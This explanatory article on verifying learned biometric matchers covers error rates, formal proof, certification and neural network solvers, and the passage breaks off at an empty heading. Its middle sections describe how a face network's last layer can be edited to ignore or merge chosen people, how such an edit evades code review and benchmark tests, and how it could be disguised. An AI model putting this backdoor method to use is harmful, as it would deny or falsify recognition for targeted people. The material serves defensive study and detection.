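# Verifying biometric systems that learn: formal proof, statistical certification and adversarial testing

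## How a learned matcher works and what software verification can check

Biometric recognition means recognising people automatically from physical or behavioural traits such as the face, fingerprints, irises or voice. Phones use it to unlock, border agencies to check travellers and police forces to look for suspects. *Biometrics* (Jain, Deb and Engelsma, 2021) dates the first paper on automated fingerprint recognition to 1963 and the first available identification systems to the mid-1980s. Older methods compared features that engineers had picked by hand, such as the points where a fingerprint ridge ends or forks. In current systems, a neural network usually learns the features from labelled examples, which for faces means millions of photographs.

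The change matters for verification, which means establishing that a system does what it should. Engineers have good methods for checking a program against a specification, a precise statement of what the program must do, and those methods still apply to most of a biometric system. They work less well on the matcher, which is the trained network together with the rule that decides whether two samples come from the same person. A matcher's code can be free of bugs while the system still confuses two people, because the matcher's decisions depend mostly on numbers fitted during training, and nobody can specify a correct decision in terms of pixels.

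### From image to decision

A face comparison starts with a camera frame and a reference, the stored record of a known person. *Frankenstein in the Pipeline* (2026), a critique of facial recognition, gives typical sizes for the data at each step. The frame holds about two million pixel values. A detector, usually also a neural network, finds the face and marks five landmarks on it. Alignment software then rotates, scales and crops the picture so that the landmarks fall at standard positions, leaving a square of 112 by 112 pixels (12,544 in total). The recognition network turns that square into an embedding, a list of 512 numbers. Comparing two embeddings gives a single similarity score.

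*On Pairwise Quantile Regression* (2026) describes how the network learns to produce embeddings. Engineers first train it to name the person in each photograph of a large labelled collection. They then ignore the names and use the output of the second-to-last layer as the embedding, because photographs of one person tend to produce similar numbers there, even for people who were not in the training collection. Training methods such as ArcFace, which many current systems use, add a geometric constraint that pushes the embeddings of different people further apart. These patterns are observed in practice, but training does not guarantee that they will hold for the next face.

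The usual similarity score is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings:

S = (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

Here x is the embedding of the new sample, y is the reference, x · y is the sum of the products of their corresponding numbers, and ‖x‖ is the length of x, the square root of the sum of its squares. For example, with embeddings of only three numbers, a reference y = (2, 1, 2) and a new sample x = (2, 2, 1) have a sum of products of 4 + 2 + 2 = 8. Both have length 3, so the score is 8/9, or about 0.89. Another sample, z = (1, −2, 2), also has length 3, but its sum of products with the reference is 2 − 2 + 4 = 4, so it scores 4/9, or about 0.44. Doubling every number in a sample doesn't change its score, because the formula divides by the length. Many systems therefore rescale each embedding to length 1 beforehand, a step called normalisation, so that the comparison is just one sum of products.

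In the last step, the matcher compares the score with a threshold and declares a match if the score is higher. *City Sentinel* (2026), a design for a surveillance system, sets the threshold at 0.35. *Drishti AI-Event Guardian* (2026), a design for monitoring large crowds that also searches for missing people, sets it at 0.72. Both x and z would match the reference at 0.35, but only x would at 0.72. Both designs use ArcFace networks and 512-number embeddings, so the difference comes from their developers' choices. The crowd system's developers picked their threshold using 200 test pairs, a small sample for a system meant to search up to 50,000 embeddings. On those pairs, 93% of the declared matches were right, and the system found 81% of the true matches.

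### Two errors that trade against each other

A genuine comparison is between two samples from the same person, and an impostor comparison is between samples from two different people. At a given threshold, the false match rate (FMR) is the share of impostor comparisons that the matcher classifies as matches, and the false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of genuine comparisons that it classifies as non-matches.

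Suppose a toy test has five genuine comparisons, with scores of 0.91, 0.84, 0.78, 0.66 and 0.41, and five impostor comparisons, with scores of 0.52, 0.38, 0.20, 0.11 and −0.05. Moving the threshold gives these results:

| Threshold | Impostor pairs accepted | FMR | Genuine pairs rejected | FNMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 2 of 5 | 40% | 0 of 5 | 0% |
| 0.40 | 1 of 5 | 20% | 0 of 5 | 0% |
| 0.60 | 0 of 5 | 0% | 1 of 5 | 20% |
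| 0.72 | 0 of 5 | 0% | 2 of 5 | 40% |

No threshold gets all ten pairs right, because one impostor pair (0.52) scores higher than one genuine pair (0.41). Raising the threshold can lower the FMR but never the FNMR. To lower both at once, developers need a better network or better images. One error rate is not enough to judge a matcher, since a matcher that rejects everybody has an FMR of zero, so researchers usually fix one rate and report the other. *Compatibility of Face Embeddings Across Deep Neural Networks* (2026), for example, reports the share of genuine pairs that a matcher accepts when the threshold allows an FMR of 1%.

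BIO-iTC's *collaborative PP-Module for Biometric enrolment and verification* (2026), a draft set of security requirements for devices that unlock by face, eye, fingerprint or vein, defines the FMR to cover only "zero-effort" impostors, people who present their own face or finger without trying to fool the system. The rate therefore excludes anyone who wears a mask or computes an image designed to fool the network. It is also measured per attempt, whereas the false accept rate is measured per transaction, which may include several attempts. If a phone allows five attempts at an FMR of 0.01%, a stranger's chance of getting in could be as high as 0.05%.

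### Searching a database

Unlocking a phone takes a one-to-one comparison to check whether the user is the owner. Biometric specialists call this "verification", which is unrelated to software verification. A police search is one-to-many, comparing one new sample with every reference in a database. For people who are not in the database, the error rate that matters is the false positive identification rate (FPIR), the share of searches for them that still return someone.

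The FPIR follows from the FMR if every comparison in a search is independent of the others. One comparison with a stranger correctly fails to match with probability 1 − FMR. All N comparisons correctly fail with probability (1 − FMR)^N. The chance that at least one goes wrong is therefore

FPIR = 1 − (1 − FMR)^N

With an FMR of one in a million and a million references, the chance of no false match is (0.999999)^1,000,000, or about 0.37, so the search returns a false match about 63% of the time. A threshold whose error rate looks negligible for a phone therefore makes a national database close to unusable. The smaller sizes in the table below are those of the three image collections searched in *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (2026), and the percentages come from the formula.

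| References in the database | FPIR at an FMR of 1 in 10,000 | FPIR at an FMR of 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 4.9% | 0.05% |
| 5,000 | 39% | 0.5% |
| 24,000 | 91% | 2.4% |
| 1,000,000 | almost 100% | 63% |

The formula can also be solved for the FMR that a large search needs. Jain and colleagues cite a face recognition test by NIST, the US standards institute, with 12 million references and an FPIR of one in a thousand. If the comparisons were independent, that would require an FMR of about one in 12 billion. Stricter thresholds also miss more true matches, and at this setting a leading algorithm of the time failed to find 5.8% of the people who were in the database.

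Real comparisons are not independent, because all comparisons in one search share the same photograph. *On Pairwise Quantile Regression* points out that scores may depend on image quality, age group and other attributes of both pictures. Suppose one person in ten matches strangers at a rate of one in 100,000 and the other nine never do. The average FMR is still one in a million, but a search of a million references now returns a false match almost every time for that one person and never for the rest. The overall FPIR is therefore 10%, lower than the 63% given by the formula. The formula also does not show that all the false alarms fall on the same people.

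Some searches use no threshold and return the most similar faces, so they always return someone, whether or not the right person is in the collection. The photo lineup study used this to find lookalikes. For each suspect, the researchers excluded all of the suspect's own images and took the most similar remaining face from collections of 500, 5,000 and 24,000 images. They wanted to see how the choice affects people's decisions in a six-photo lineup. Adding images to a collection either produces a closer lookalike or leaves the closest one unchanged.

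### What conventional verification checks

Conventional verification starts from the specification. Engineers write tests for each requirement and record which tests exercise it, so that a reviewer can trace any requirement to its tests. They measure code coverage, the share of the program's statements and branches that the tests run. For critical software they may also prove properties mathematically. Such a proof shows that if one condition, the precondition, holds before a piece of code runs, another, the postcondition, always holds afterwards. It covers every input that meets the precondition, not only the inputs that the engineers tested.

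One of the best-known demonstrations of these methods is a biometric system. Tokeneer controls the door of a secure room and opens it if a visitor's smartcard and fingerprint both pass its checks. *Engineering the Tokeneer Enclave Protection Software* (Barnes, Chapman and colleagues, 2006) describes a rebuild of the system's core, commissioned by the US National Security Agency. The developers wrote a functional specification of about 100 pages in Z, a notation based on logic and set theory. They refined it into a more detailed design and coded that design in SPARK, a restricted form of the Ada language with tools for proof. They tested against the refined specification and added tests until every statement and branch had run. The core was 9,939 lines of Ada, and the whole project took 260 person-days. Independent testers found no defects in the core; the two failures they logged were omissions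 in the user manual. AdaCore's *Tokeneer Fully Verified with SPARK 2014* (2018) reports that the company later moved the code to a newer version of SPARK and verified it again.

The Tokeneer verification did not cover the fingerprint comparison. The biometric subsystem sat outside the verified core, and a simulator stood in for the fingerprint reader. *Tokeneer in Isabelle/UTP* (Foster, Gleirscher and Nemouchi, 2019) rebuilds the specification in Isabelle, a program that checks mathematical proofs. In this version, the door controller receives a finger as one of three labels: no fingerprint, bad fingerprint or good fingerprint. The condition "FingerOK" holds when the label is "good". One of the invariants, which are conditions that the station's operations must preserve, is that the station waits for a visitor to enter only if the card carries a valid authorisation or the finger has the label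 "good". If the matcher were replaced with one that labels every finger "good", this invariant would still hold, but the fingerprint check would no longer stop a thief with a stolen card.

The same division applies to a face recognition system. Normalisation has a clear precondition, a vector of 512 finite numbers that are not all zero, and a clear postcondition, a vector that points in the same direction and has length 1, up to rounding. The comparison rule must return "match" exactly when the score exceeds the threshold. An evaluator can also check the rules for storage and access control. BIO-iTC's draft forbids a device from storing unencrypted biometric data in readable permanent memory or sending it outside the security boundary, and it allows enrolment only after the user has authenticated by other means, such as a password. A tester can try to enrol a face without the password and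 see whether the device refuses.

Code coverage is less useful for checking a learned matcher. The code that runs a network consists of a few short loops that repeatedly multiply, add and apply a simple function to the result. One photograph exercises nearly all of it, and two comparisons, one on each side of the threshold, cover the final branch. Replacing all the weights, the numbers fitted in training, with random ones would leave coverage at 100%. A proof that the loops compute exactly what the weights prescribe would also still hold.

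A useful postcondition for the whole matcher would be "the output is 'match' if and only if both images show the same person". Its meaning is clear, but a proof tool needs it expressed as a condition on two grids of pixel values, and no such condition exists. A list of labelled examples covers only those examples, and a second matcher used as the definition would need a specification of its own. Even an ideal rule would have difficulty with identical twins, whose photographs may differ less than two photographs of one person taken ten years apart.

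Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) describe this difficulty in general terms in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*. When a larger program needs to compute something about real objects, engineers convert the objects into numbers, run the network on them and convert its output back. Proof tools work on the numbers, but the requirement concerns the real objects and what the output means for them. Cordeiro and colleagues call this the "embedding gap", where "embedding" means any conversion of real objects into a network's input. They add that in most cases even the inputs a network will meet in operation have no precise mathematical definition. Verifiers usually check only small regions around known examples instead.

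Requirements are easier to write for a network that advises pilots on avoiding collisions than for one that matches faces. The collision network takes five measurements that an engineer can interpret, including the distance and angle to the other aircraft. One requirement is that it must not advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. An engineer can write this directly as ranges for the five inputs and a condition on the output. A single pixel in a photograph has no comparable meaning, so nobody has written such a list of requirements for faces.

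### Three separate questions

Claims that someone has "verified" a biometric system can refer to very different achievements. It helps to keep three questions apart:

1. Does the code run the model correctly?
2. Does the model satisfy a stated mathematical property?
3. What errors does the matcher make on a real population?

Correct execution is the closest of these to ordinary software verification, but it is still hard to verify. Cordeiro and colleagues explain that the tools that prove properties of networks usually examine a translation of the network into a common exchange format, and the running program may differ from that translation. The format's documentation describes convolution, a basic operation in image networks, in one sentence with no proper mathematical definition. Proofs may also assume exact real numbers, whereas computers round. A matcher's score that is within a rounding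 error of the threshold can therefore count as a match in the proof but a non-match on the device.

Brucker and Stell (2025), in *Formalizing Neural Networks*, address this part of the problem with the proof checker Isabelle. Their software imports a trained network and its weights into Isabelle, and they prove that different mathematical representations of such a network are equivalent. They also verify properties of example networks, one dealing with compass directions and one with lines on a small grid. These are far smaller than a face recognition network, which typically has tens of millions of weights.

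Mathematical properties of the model can be precise and still have little to do with identity. The standard example is robustness. A network f is robust around an image x̂ if every image x within a small distance ε of it produces an output within a small distance δ of f(x̂):

‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ε implies ‖f(x̂) − f(x)‖ ≤ δ

Automated solvers can sometimes prove such a statement for every image in the region. This property is useful because it rules out attacks that rely on tiny changes to the picture. But a network that gave every face the same embedding would also satisfy it, with δ equal to zero, and would have an FMR of 100% at any threshold below 1. Conversely, Cordeiro and colleagues recall the finding that even the most accurate networks fail to be robust.

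Error rates on a population therefore have to be measured separately, by collecting samples from people, running the comparisons and counting the errors. The result holds for people and conditions like those in the test, at the threshold used in the test, and its statistical uncertainty depends on how many people took part.

### What the highest assurance levels demand

Security certification is one example of how a trained network fits poorly with the established methods. Common Criteria (2022), the current edition of an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products, defines seven evaluation assurance levels, EAL1 to EAL7. At EAL1, an evaluator checks that the product works as its documentation describes. EAL4 is the highest level likely to be economical for an existing product line. From EAL5, the target for Tokeneer, the design description has to be semi-formal, and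 EAL6 adds a formal model of selected security policies. EAL7 requires "minimally complex" internals and adds formal specification, a formal presentation of the high-level design, tests that reach down to the implementation, and a complete independent repetition of the developer's tests.

The standard limits the practical use of EAL7 to products with "tightly focused security functionality". According to JIWG, a European working group on interpreting the Common Criteria, chips and Java Card platforms (the software on many smartcards) have accounted for almost all certifications at EAL6 and EAL7 in 20 years. The 2022 edition added a requirement for a formal model of a product's entire security functionality. This has proved hard for complex products, and ENISA's *Formal methods* (2025), guidance from the EU's cybersecurity agency, allows partial models during the transition. Even EAL7 certification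 does not amount to a proof of the running code. *Verification and seL4* (Heiser, 2021), a lecture on a formally verified operating-system kernel, lists the treatment of the implementation at EAL7 as informal.

Brucker and Stell explain why a trained network does not fit the highest levels of the Common Criteria or of BS EN 50128, a comparable safety standard. These levels require a formal specification and requirements that reviewers can trace through to tests of the implementation. The available tools assume program code that people can read, and a trained network has none. No line of code or identifiable group of weights implements a requirement such as telling two brothers apart. The demand for minimal complexity is just as hard to reconcile with tens of millions of fitted parameters. A developer can leave the matcher outside the certified boundary, as the Tokeneer team did, but then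 the certificate covers the software that controls the door and not the judgement about whose finger it was.

Certifiers have accepted a different sort of requirement for biometric products. ISO/IEC (2020) supplemented the Common Criteria with separate rules for evaluating recognition performance, and BIO-iTC's draft sets numerical limits. Its rules on storage and protected processing are ordinary specifications, but for the matcher it requires an FMR of at most 0.01% and an FNMR of at most 5%, each as an upper limit at a confidence level of 80% or more. This requirement limits how often the matcher may be wrong without describing a face or a finger, and a laboratory can check it only by testing people.

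## A face matcher altered to fail on chosen people

The FMR and FNMR are averages over everyone in a test, so a matcher can meet limits on both and still fail every time on one particular person. Zehavi, Nitzan and Shamir (2023), in *Facial Misrecognition Systems*, showed that an attacker can produce such a matcher. They changed some of the weights in a public face recognition network so that it either failed to recognise a chosen person or confused two chosen people with each other. The altered network worked almost as well as before for everyone else.

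Security researchers call a hidden alteration of this kind a backdoor. Most backdoors need a trigger, such as a sticker or a special pair of glasses, to switch on the bad behaviour, but this one works on ordinary photographs of the chosen people. Dumford and Scheirer had already altered a face network's weights so that it accepted one person as another without a trigger (*Backdooring Convolutional Neural Networks via Targeted Weight Perturbations*, 2018). They tried many random changes and kept those that reduced accuracy by less than 1.5 percentage points. Zehavi and colleagues estimate that method's average success rate at about 37%, compared with about 95% in their own most comparable experiment.

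### The experiment

Many developers download a free network and retrain only its last layer. An attacker could therefore publish an altered copy and describe it as a retrained version. Zehavi and colleagues assumed an attacker who changes only the last layer, adds no code and has photographs only of the targets. This attacker does not know which people the finished system will enrol or what matching threshold it will use.

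The edit hides someone by making the last layer discard what the embeddings of that person's photographs have in common. What remains varies between photographs, so the matcher scores two pictures of that person as it would pictures of two different people. The edit merges two people by making the layer discard what distinguishes their embeddings. It requires no training and removes very little from other people's embeddings.

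The researchers used FaceNet, a popular network with 512-number embeddings. To measure accuracy on other people, they used Labeled Faces in the Wild, a standard benchmark of 3,000 genuine and 3,000 impostor pairs. They repeated the alteration 100 times for each target, each time computing it from 90% of the target's photographs and testing it on the rest.

| Alteration | Accuracy on the benchmark | How often the alteration worked |
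|---|---|---|
| None | 99.35% | – |
| One celebrity hidden (ten tried) | 99.25% to 99.38% | 97.02% to 98.31% |
| All ten hidden in one network | 98.87% | 96.39% to 97.81% |
| One pair merged (four tried) | 99.23% to 99.33% | 98.14% to 98.47% |
| All four pairs merged in one network | 98.98% | 97.91% to 99.07% |

The 98.47% figure is for Morgan Freeman and Scarlett Johansson, whom the researchers picked because they look very different. For seven of the ten hidden celebrities, accuracy on the benchmark fell by less than 0.05 percentage points, if at all. The rows with several alterations matter because different attackers could edit the same public network one after another, without knowing of each other, and all the edits would still work.

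How often merging works depends heavily on the threshold. On a harder version of the benchmark, whose impostor pairs look alike, the best threshold is stricter. Merging randomly chosen pairs worked only 67.5% to 77.5% of the time there, compared with 89.7% to 94.8% on the standard version. Hiding worked slightly better than on the standard version, at about 99.5%. A phone that meets BIO-iTC's FMR limit of 0.01% would probably need a stricter threshold than the one in the main experiment, which would make impersonation harder and hiding easier. The experiment covers only one network design, with two sets of weights.

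### Why the usual checks pass

A code review does not reveal the alteration, because the code is unchanged. The altered network has the same layers and number of weights as the original. Only the values of the weights differ, and reviewers cannot interpret them.

Code coverage can help detect an ordinary software backdoor. If a programmer adds a line that grants access to one particular name, normal tests never run that line, and the coverage report marks it as not run. The altered matcher has no such line, so its coverage stays the same. A proof that the code applies the weights correctly also still holds, because it covers any weights.

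Certificates against small image changes guarantee that a decision is stable, even if it is wrong, so one could guarantee that a hidden person stays unrecognised. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) explain in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that defences using certificates based on added noise rely on the model being right about most inputs close to the one being classified. An attacker who builds the model can make it wrong about all of them. Zehavi and colleagues also argue that existing certificates and trigger detectors do not apply to their edit, though they did not run any of them on the altered networks.

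### How an average hides one person

Benchmark accuracy is the only one of these checks that involves faces and identities, but one person has little effect on it. If a test has n genuine pairs and the target supplies k of them, failing on all k raises the FNMR by at most k/n. With 3 pairs out of 3,000, that is 0.1 percentage points, so a matcher with an FNMR of 1% would go from 30 errors to at most 33. If the pairs are independent, chance alone typically moves the count by about five from one test to the next, so nobody would notice the extra three.

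The benchmark in the experiment was even less likely to reveal the edit. It draws its 3,000 genuine pairs from 5,749 people, or about half a pair per person. When the researchers chose targets at random, they excluded anyone who appeared in the benchmark, so the accuracy figures for those runs measure only the edit's side effects on other people.

Merged pairs are even harder to catch. A test reveals that two people have been merged only if it compares a photograph of one with a photograph of the other. The 5,749 people form about 16.5 million pairs, and 3,000 impostor comparisons cover at most one in 5,500 of them.

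Reporting errors for each person is a better way to detect a matcher altered to fail on chosen people than adding more people to the test, which shrinks each person's share of the average. At a false non-match rate of 1%, a given person would fail three out of three comparisons by chance about once in a million times, if the comparisons were independent. But one bad photograph can spoil several comparisons, so three failures are a reason to investigate, not proof of tampering.

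A test also has to include the people the matcher was altered to fail on. Before using a new matcher, a police force could compare several photographs of each person on its watch list, which would probably expose anyone the matcher had been altered to miss. Comparing everyone on the list with everyone else on it would expose two members whom the matcher had been altered to treat as the same person, but not a member matched to someone outside the list, which is the alteration an impostor with someone else's passport needs. A small group also has little effect on the overall error rate, which can hide high error rates within that group, so evaluators report errors by group as well.

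### Knowing where the weights came from

Users can avoid many altered files by checking their origin. A publisher can release a cryptographic hash of the weights, a short code that changes if the file does. A digital signature also proves who released the file, because the publisher signs it with a secret key and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Both methods catch a file that someone swapped or edited on its way to the user, but they don't help if the attacker is the publisher and openly offers the altered network as an improved version.

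A user who also has the original network can compare the two. A difference confined to the last layer could come from honest retraining or a malicious edit, so the user would have to run both networks on many pairs of faces and examine those on which they disagree. Examining the weights may be more direct. The edit discards what the target's photographs have in common, so a defender could work out what the new layer discards and search a photo collection for faces that match it. Zehavi and colleagues did not try this.

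In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) propose using a backdoor to prove who trained a network. The trainer generates the first layer's random weights together with a secret input, for which the network gives almost the same output as for an input of all zeros. Anyone shown the secret input can check this by running the network twice, but under standard cryptographic assumptions only the trainer can find such an input. Others could reuse the input once it is revealed, so the researchers suggest zero-knowledge proofs, which would let the trainer prove they know it without revealing it.

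The method requires a first layer of random weights that compresses the input and stays fixed during training, and later layers that neither magnify nor shrink differences too much. Face networks usually train their first layer, so the method does not fit them without changes. It also proves less than a hash does. An edit like the one to FaceNet, which discards information in the last layer, would not push two nearly identical outputs apart, so the proof would probably still succeed.

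### Searching for the alteration

Zehavi and colleagues found that a defender can detect their edit, without knowing the target, by computing the rank of the last layer's weight matrix. Ordinary training almost always leaves this matrix with full rank, meaning that its outputs can vary in every available direction, but the edit discards information and so lowers the rank. They also describe a variant that restores full rank while still ignoring the same information. They argue mathematically that it should work nearly as well, but give no separate success rates for it. Bogdanov and colleagues point out that the disguise has no rigorous guarantee against other forms of detection, so a better test may exist.

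The largest effort to find backdoors in finished models was TrojAI, a programme that the US intelligence research agency IARPA started in 2020. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes two main approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical anomalies in a model's weights. It is fast, but works best on small models with known examples for comparison, and much less well on large ones. Trigger inversion works backwards from the network to reconstruct a pattern that sets off the backdoor. It did best in the programme's competitions, but it has nothing to reconstruct when the trigger is a person's normal face. Reese and colleagues also report that nobody can yet remove a backdoor and be sure that the model is clean. They recommend combining checks on a model's origin with testing before use and monitoring afterwards.

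Formal verification has a similar gap. *VPN*, by Sun, Usman and colleagues, uses an automated solver to search for poisoning, in which an attacker plants a backdoor through corrupted training examples. The solver looks for a small patch of pixels that makes a network give the same answer for many different images. If it rules out every patch of a given size on enough test images, the network is free of that kind of backdoor. The solver handled small networks for handwritten digits and traffic signs. For bigger networks, Sun and colleagues train a small network on the same data, search it for such a patch and try the patch on the original. This would miss an edit made to the original after training, because the small network would be trained on clean data and would not contain the edit.

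Recent defences designed for face recognition also concentrate on triggers. *From Detection to Correction* (Wahida, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) uses five AI models that interpret images and vote on whether a photograph contains a trigger, such as unusual make-up. The paper reports detecting and correcting every poisoned image in its tests. An unaltered photograph of someone the matcher has been made to fail on contains no trigger for these models to detect.

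Comparing two networks is more promising for this case. In *Model Pairing Using Embedding Translation for Backdoor Attack Detection*, Unnervik, Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues (2024) run every photograph through two independently trained face networks. They convert one network's embeddings into the other's format, using a simple mapping learned from unlabelled faces, and treat low similarity between the two as a warning sign. They tested this on backdoors triggered by visible patterns. In principle, it should also flag photographs of a person the network was altered to fail on, because the altered network would represent them very differently from an unaltered one, but they did not test edits of that kind.

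In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) proves that if an attacker works only through the labels of poisoned training examples, a defender with full access to the model and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can repeat the training and learn the same trigger rule. The proof does not cover weights that someone edits directly, but the rule in the FaceNet edit is simply that the photograph shows a certain person. Anyone who suspects the right person can confirm it with a few pictures, though it is hard to know whom to suspect.

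### What "undetectable" means in theory

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that some backdoors are impossible to detect in practice. Their two main results rest on different assumptions.

One method works on any model whose user can submit inputs and see outputs but cannot inspect the weights. Like most of modern cryptography, the method depends on the assumption that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. The attacker adds a signature check to the model, so that any input carrying a valid hidden signature gets whatever answer the attacker wants. Without the secret key, no efficient algorithm can find even one input on which the altered and original models differ.

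The other result holds even if the user sees all the weights and the training data. It covers only certain networks with a single hidden layer, whose first-layer weights are random and fixed. It also assumes that certain mathematical problems, such as finding short vectors in high-dimensional lattices, are hard. The attacker follows the agreed training method exactly and tampers only with the random numbers. Bogdanov and colleagues extend this type of result to some deep networks, under the restrictions described above. They also note that the lattice-based version from 2022 has a weakness, because someone without the key can find inputs that fool the network at least as effectively as someone with the key can.

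Under these assumptions, no efficient test can reliably find every backdoor by examining a finished model. The result also limits formal verification. In a backdoored network of this type, every input has a close neighbour that the network classifies differently, yet no efficient test can distinguish the network from a clean one. An efficient, sound verifier that could certify the clean networks as robust would distinguish them, so no such verifier can exist for these networks.

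The theorem does not show that the FaceNet edit is undetectable. The second result does not apply to FaceNet, which is a deep network, and the edit has no cryptographic protection. The backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues also require the attacker to use a secret key to alter each input slightly, which someone walking past a camera cannot easily do.

The theorem also does not rule out preventing backdoors during training. A client can ask for a mathematical proof that the trainer ran an agreed method on agreed data, but the proof must also cover the random numbers used in training. Producing the proof takes considerably more work than training, and the proof does not help clients who rely on the trainer to choose the method.

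Goldwasser and colleagues showed in a 2024 paper that a backdoor can sometimes be removed without being found. Suppose a program adds numbers correctly except in some secret cases. A user can split each sum into several random-looking sums, have the program solve those and combine the answers, so the secret cases rarely come up. This works because addition follows known rules. The paper extends the idea to other tasks whose correct answers have a simple mathematical form, but nobody knows of a comparable rule for deciding whether two photographs show the same person.

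## Proving properties of neural networks with automated solvers

A test of a matcher covers only the images that someone ran through it. An automated solver can sometimes determine whether a property holds for every image in a region, which may contain far more images than anyone could run. The solver needs a network and precisely defined sets of inputs and permitted outputs. It tries to prove that every input in the set gives a permitted output, or to find a counterexample, an input that gives a forbidden output. If it runs out of time first, the property is neither proved nor disproved.

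Researchers have compared these tools every year since 2020 in the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP). In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report how 13 tools performed on 3,618 problems. None of the benchmarks they describe is biometric, but the results still give a good idea of which networks and properties solvers can handle and how often solvers get the answer wrong.

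A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it always either proves a property or finds a counterexample.

### How a solver covers every input

Most of the computation in a neural network consists of weighted sums, which are easy to reason about. The difficulty comes from the simple non-linear functions between them. The most common is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. A unit is active when z is positive and inactive when z is negative.

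Take a tiny network with one input and two ReLU units:

y = ReLU(2x − 1) + ReLU(1 − 2x)

Suppose x can be anything from 0.4 to 0.6, and the property to prove is that y is at most 0.3. Trying x = 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 gives y = 0.2, 0 and 0.2. All three outputs satisfy the property, but the values of x in between remain untested.

The simplest method computes an interval for each quantity in turn. If x lies in [0.4, 0.6], then 2x − 1 lies in [−0.2, 0.2], so the first ReLU gives something in [0, 0.2]. The same holds for the second. Adding the two upper limits shows that y is at most 0.4, which is true but too weak to prove the property. The method loses precision because it treats the two units as independent. The first reaches 0.2 only at x = 0.6 and the second only at x = 0.4, so they cannot both reach it at once.

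Splitting the range at x = 0.5 solves the problem. For x in [0.4, 0.5], the first unit is always zero and the second is at most 0.2, so y is at most 0.2. For x in [0.5, 0.6], the second unit is always zero and the first is at most 0.2, so y is again at most 0.2. The two halves cover the whole range, which proves the property.

Linear bounds can give the same result without a split, because they keep track of how each quantity depends on x. If z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, the graph of ReLU(z) never rises above the straight line joining its two end points:

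ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l)

Here l = −0.2 and u = 0.2, so the first unit is at most x − 0.4 and the second is at most 0.6 − x. Adding the two bounds cancels x, so the sum of the units is at most 0.2. In deeper networks, these approximations usually get looser with each layer, so solvers combine them with splitting.

This combination is called branch and bound. The solver computes bounds for the whole region and stops if they prove the property. Otherwise it splits the region and repeats the process on each part. It can split the range of an input, as above, or split an undecided ReLU unit into its active and inactive cases. Once the state of every unit is fixed, the network is one large weighted sum, and standard methods can determine exactly whether the property holds.

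Thirty undecided units can create more than a billion cases, although good bounds rule out most of them early. Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022) note in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* that the problem is NP-complete even for ReLU networks with simple limits on inputs and outputs. No known method is therefore fast on every such network.

Disproving a property is often easier than proving it, because one input that violates it is enough. If the property were "y is at most 0.15", a solver could report x = 0.4, and anyone could confirm the violation by running the network once.

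### Writing the question for a matcher

Suppose a phone stores a reference embedding r, and x̂ is a photograph of its owner that the matcher accepts. The network f turns an image x into an embedding f(x), and t is the threshold. A reasonable property is that the matcher still accepts the owner if every pixel value changes by at most a small amount ε. Solvers look for the opposite, so the query describes a counterexample:

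|xᵢ − x̂ᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i, and score(f(x), r) ≤ t

If no image meets both conditions, the property holds. A proof that a stranger stays rejected would use the stranger's photograph as x̂ and score(f(x), r) > t as the second condition.

VNN-LIB, the format in which the competition states its properties, allows only addition, subtraction and multiplication, whereas the cosine score needs division and square roots. A little algebra avoids both. For a positive threshold, the score exceeds t exactly when f(x) · r is positive and

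(f(x) · r)² > t² (f(x) · f(x)) (r · r)

With the reference (2, 1, 2) and the embedding (2, 2, 1) from the earlier three-number example, the left side is 64. At a threshold of 0.72 the right side is about 42, so the matcher accepts. For the other sample, (1, −2, 2), the left side is 16, so the matcher rejects it. Engineers could also add the normalisation to the network as an extra layer. A power-grid benchmark does something similar with sines and cosines, which the format also lacks.

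Sometimes both images can vary, as when a border gate compares a live picture with a passport photograph and either may contain noise. To prove that two different people never match under small changes to both pictures, a solver has to analyse f(x) and f(x′) together. This requires two copies of the network with separate inputs, and the score now multiplies the outputs of one copy by those of the other.

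The first version of VNN-LIB assumed one network with one input and one output. Researchers worked around this by merging copies of a network into a single larger model. In *VNN-LIB 2.0*, Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) object that the merged file is not the one that runs in the product. Merging also prevents the solver from reusing results from one copy when analysing the other. In version 2.0, a query can declare several networks. The keyword "equal-to" marks two copies of the same model file, and "isomorphic-to" marks networks with the same structure but different weights, such as a model before and after retraining. A query can also refer to a layer inside a network, which helps if the file still contains the final layer used to identify people in the training set.

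An engineer could use "isomorphic-to" to ask whether the embeddings from a full-precision face network and its compressed phone version ever differ by more than a set amount for inputs near a given photograph. The same query could compare a public network with a suspicious copy, but the solver would return counterexamples whether the copy had been legitimately retrained or given a backdoor.

So far, tools have answered such questions only for small networks. The 2026 competition included two benchmarks available only in the new format, isomorphic_acasxu_2026 and monotonic_acasxu_2026. Judging by their names, the first compares related networks and the second compares two runs of one network. Both use the ACAS Xu aircraft collision-avoidance networks, which have about 13,000 weights and five inputs. α,β-CROWN, the overall winner, solved all 50 problems in the first benchmark. Only three other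 tools scored any points on it, solving between 32 and 40 problems each. All 50 problems in the second benchmark had counterexamples.

A proof about a matcher would cover only small changes to particular pictures. If a solver took 100 seconds for each of the 3,000 impostor pairs in Labeled Faces in the Wild, checking them all would take about 83 hours. The resulting proofs would cover 3,000 small regions, one around each pair, and the next photograph a camera takes could fall outside all of them.

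### What the tools solved in 2026

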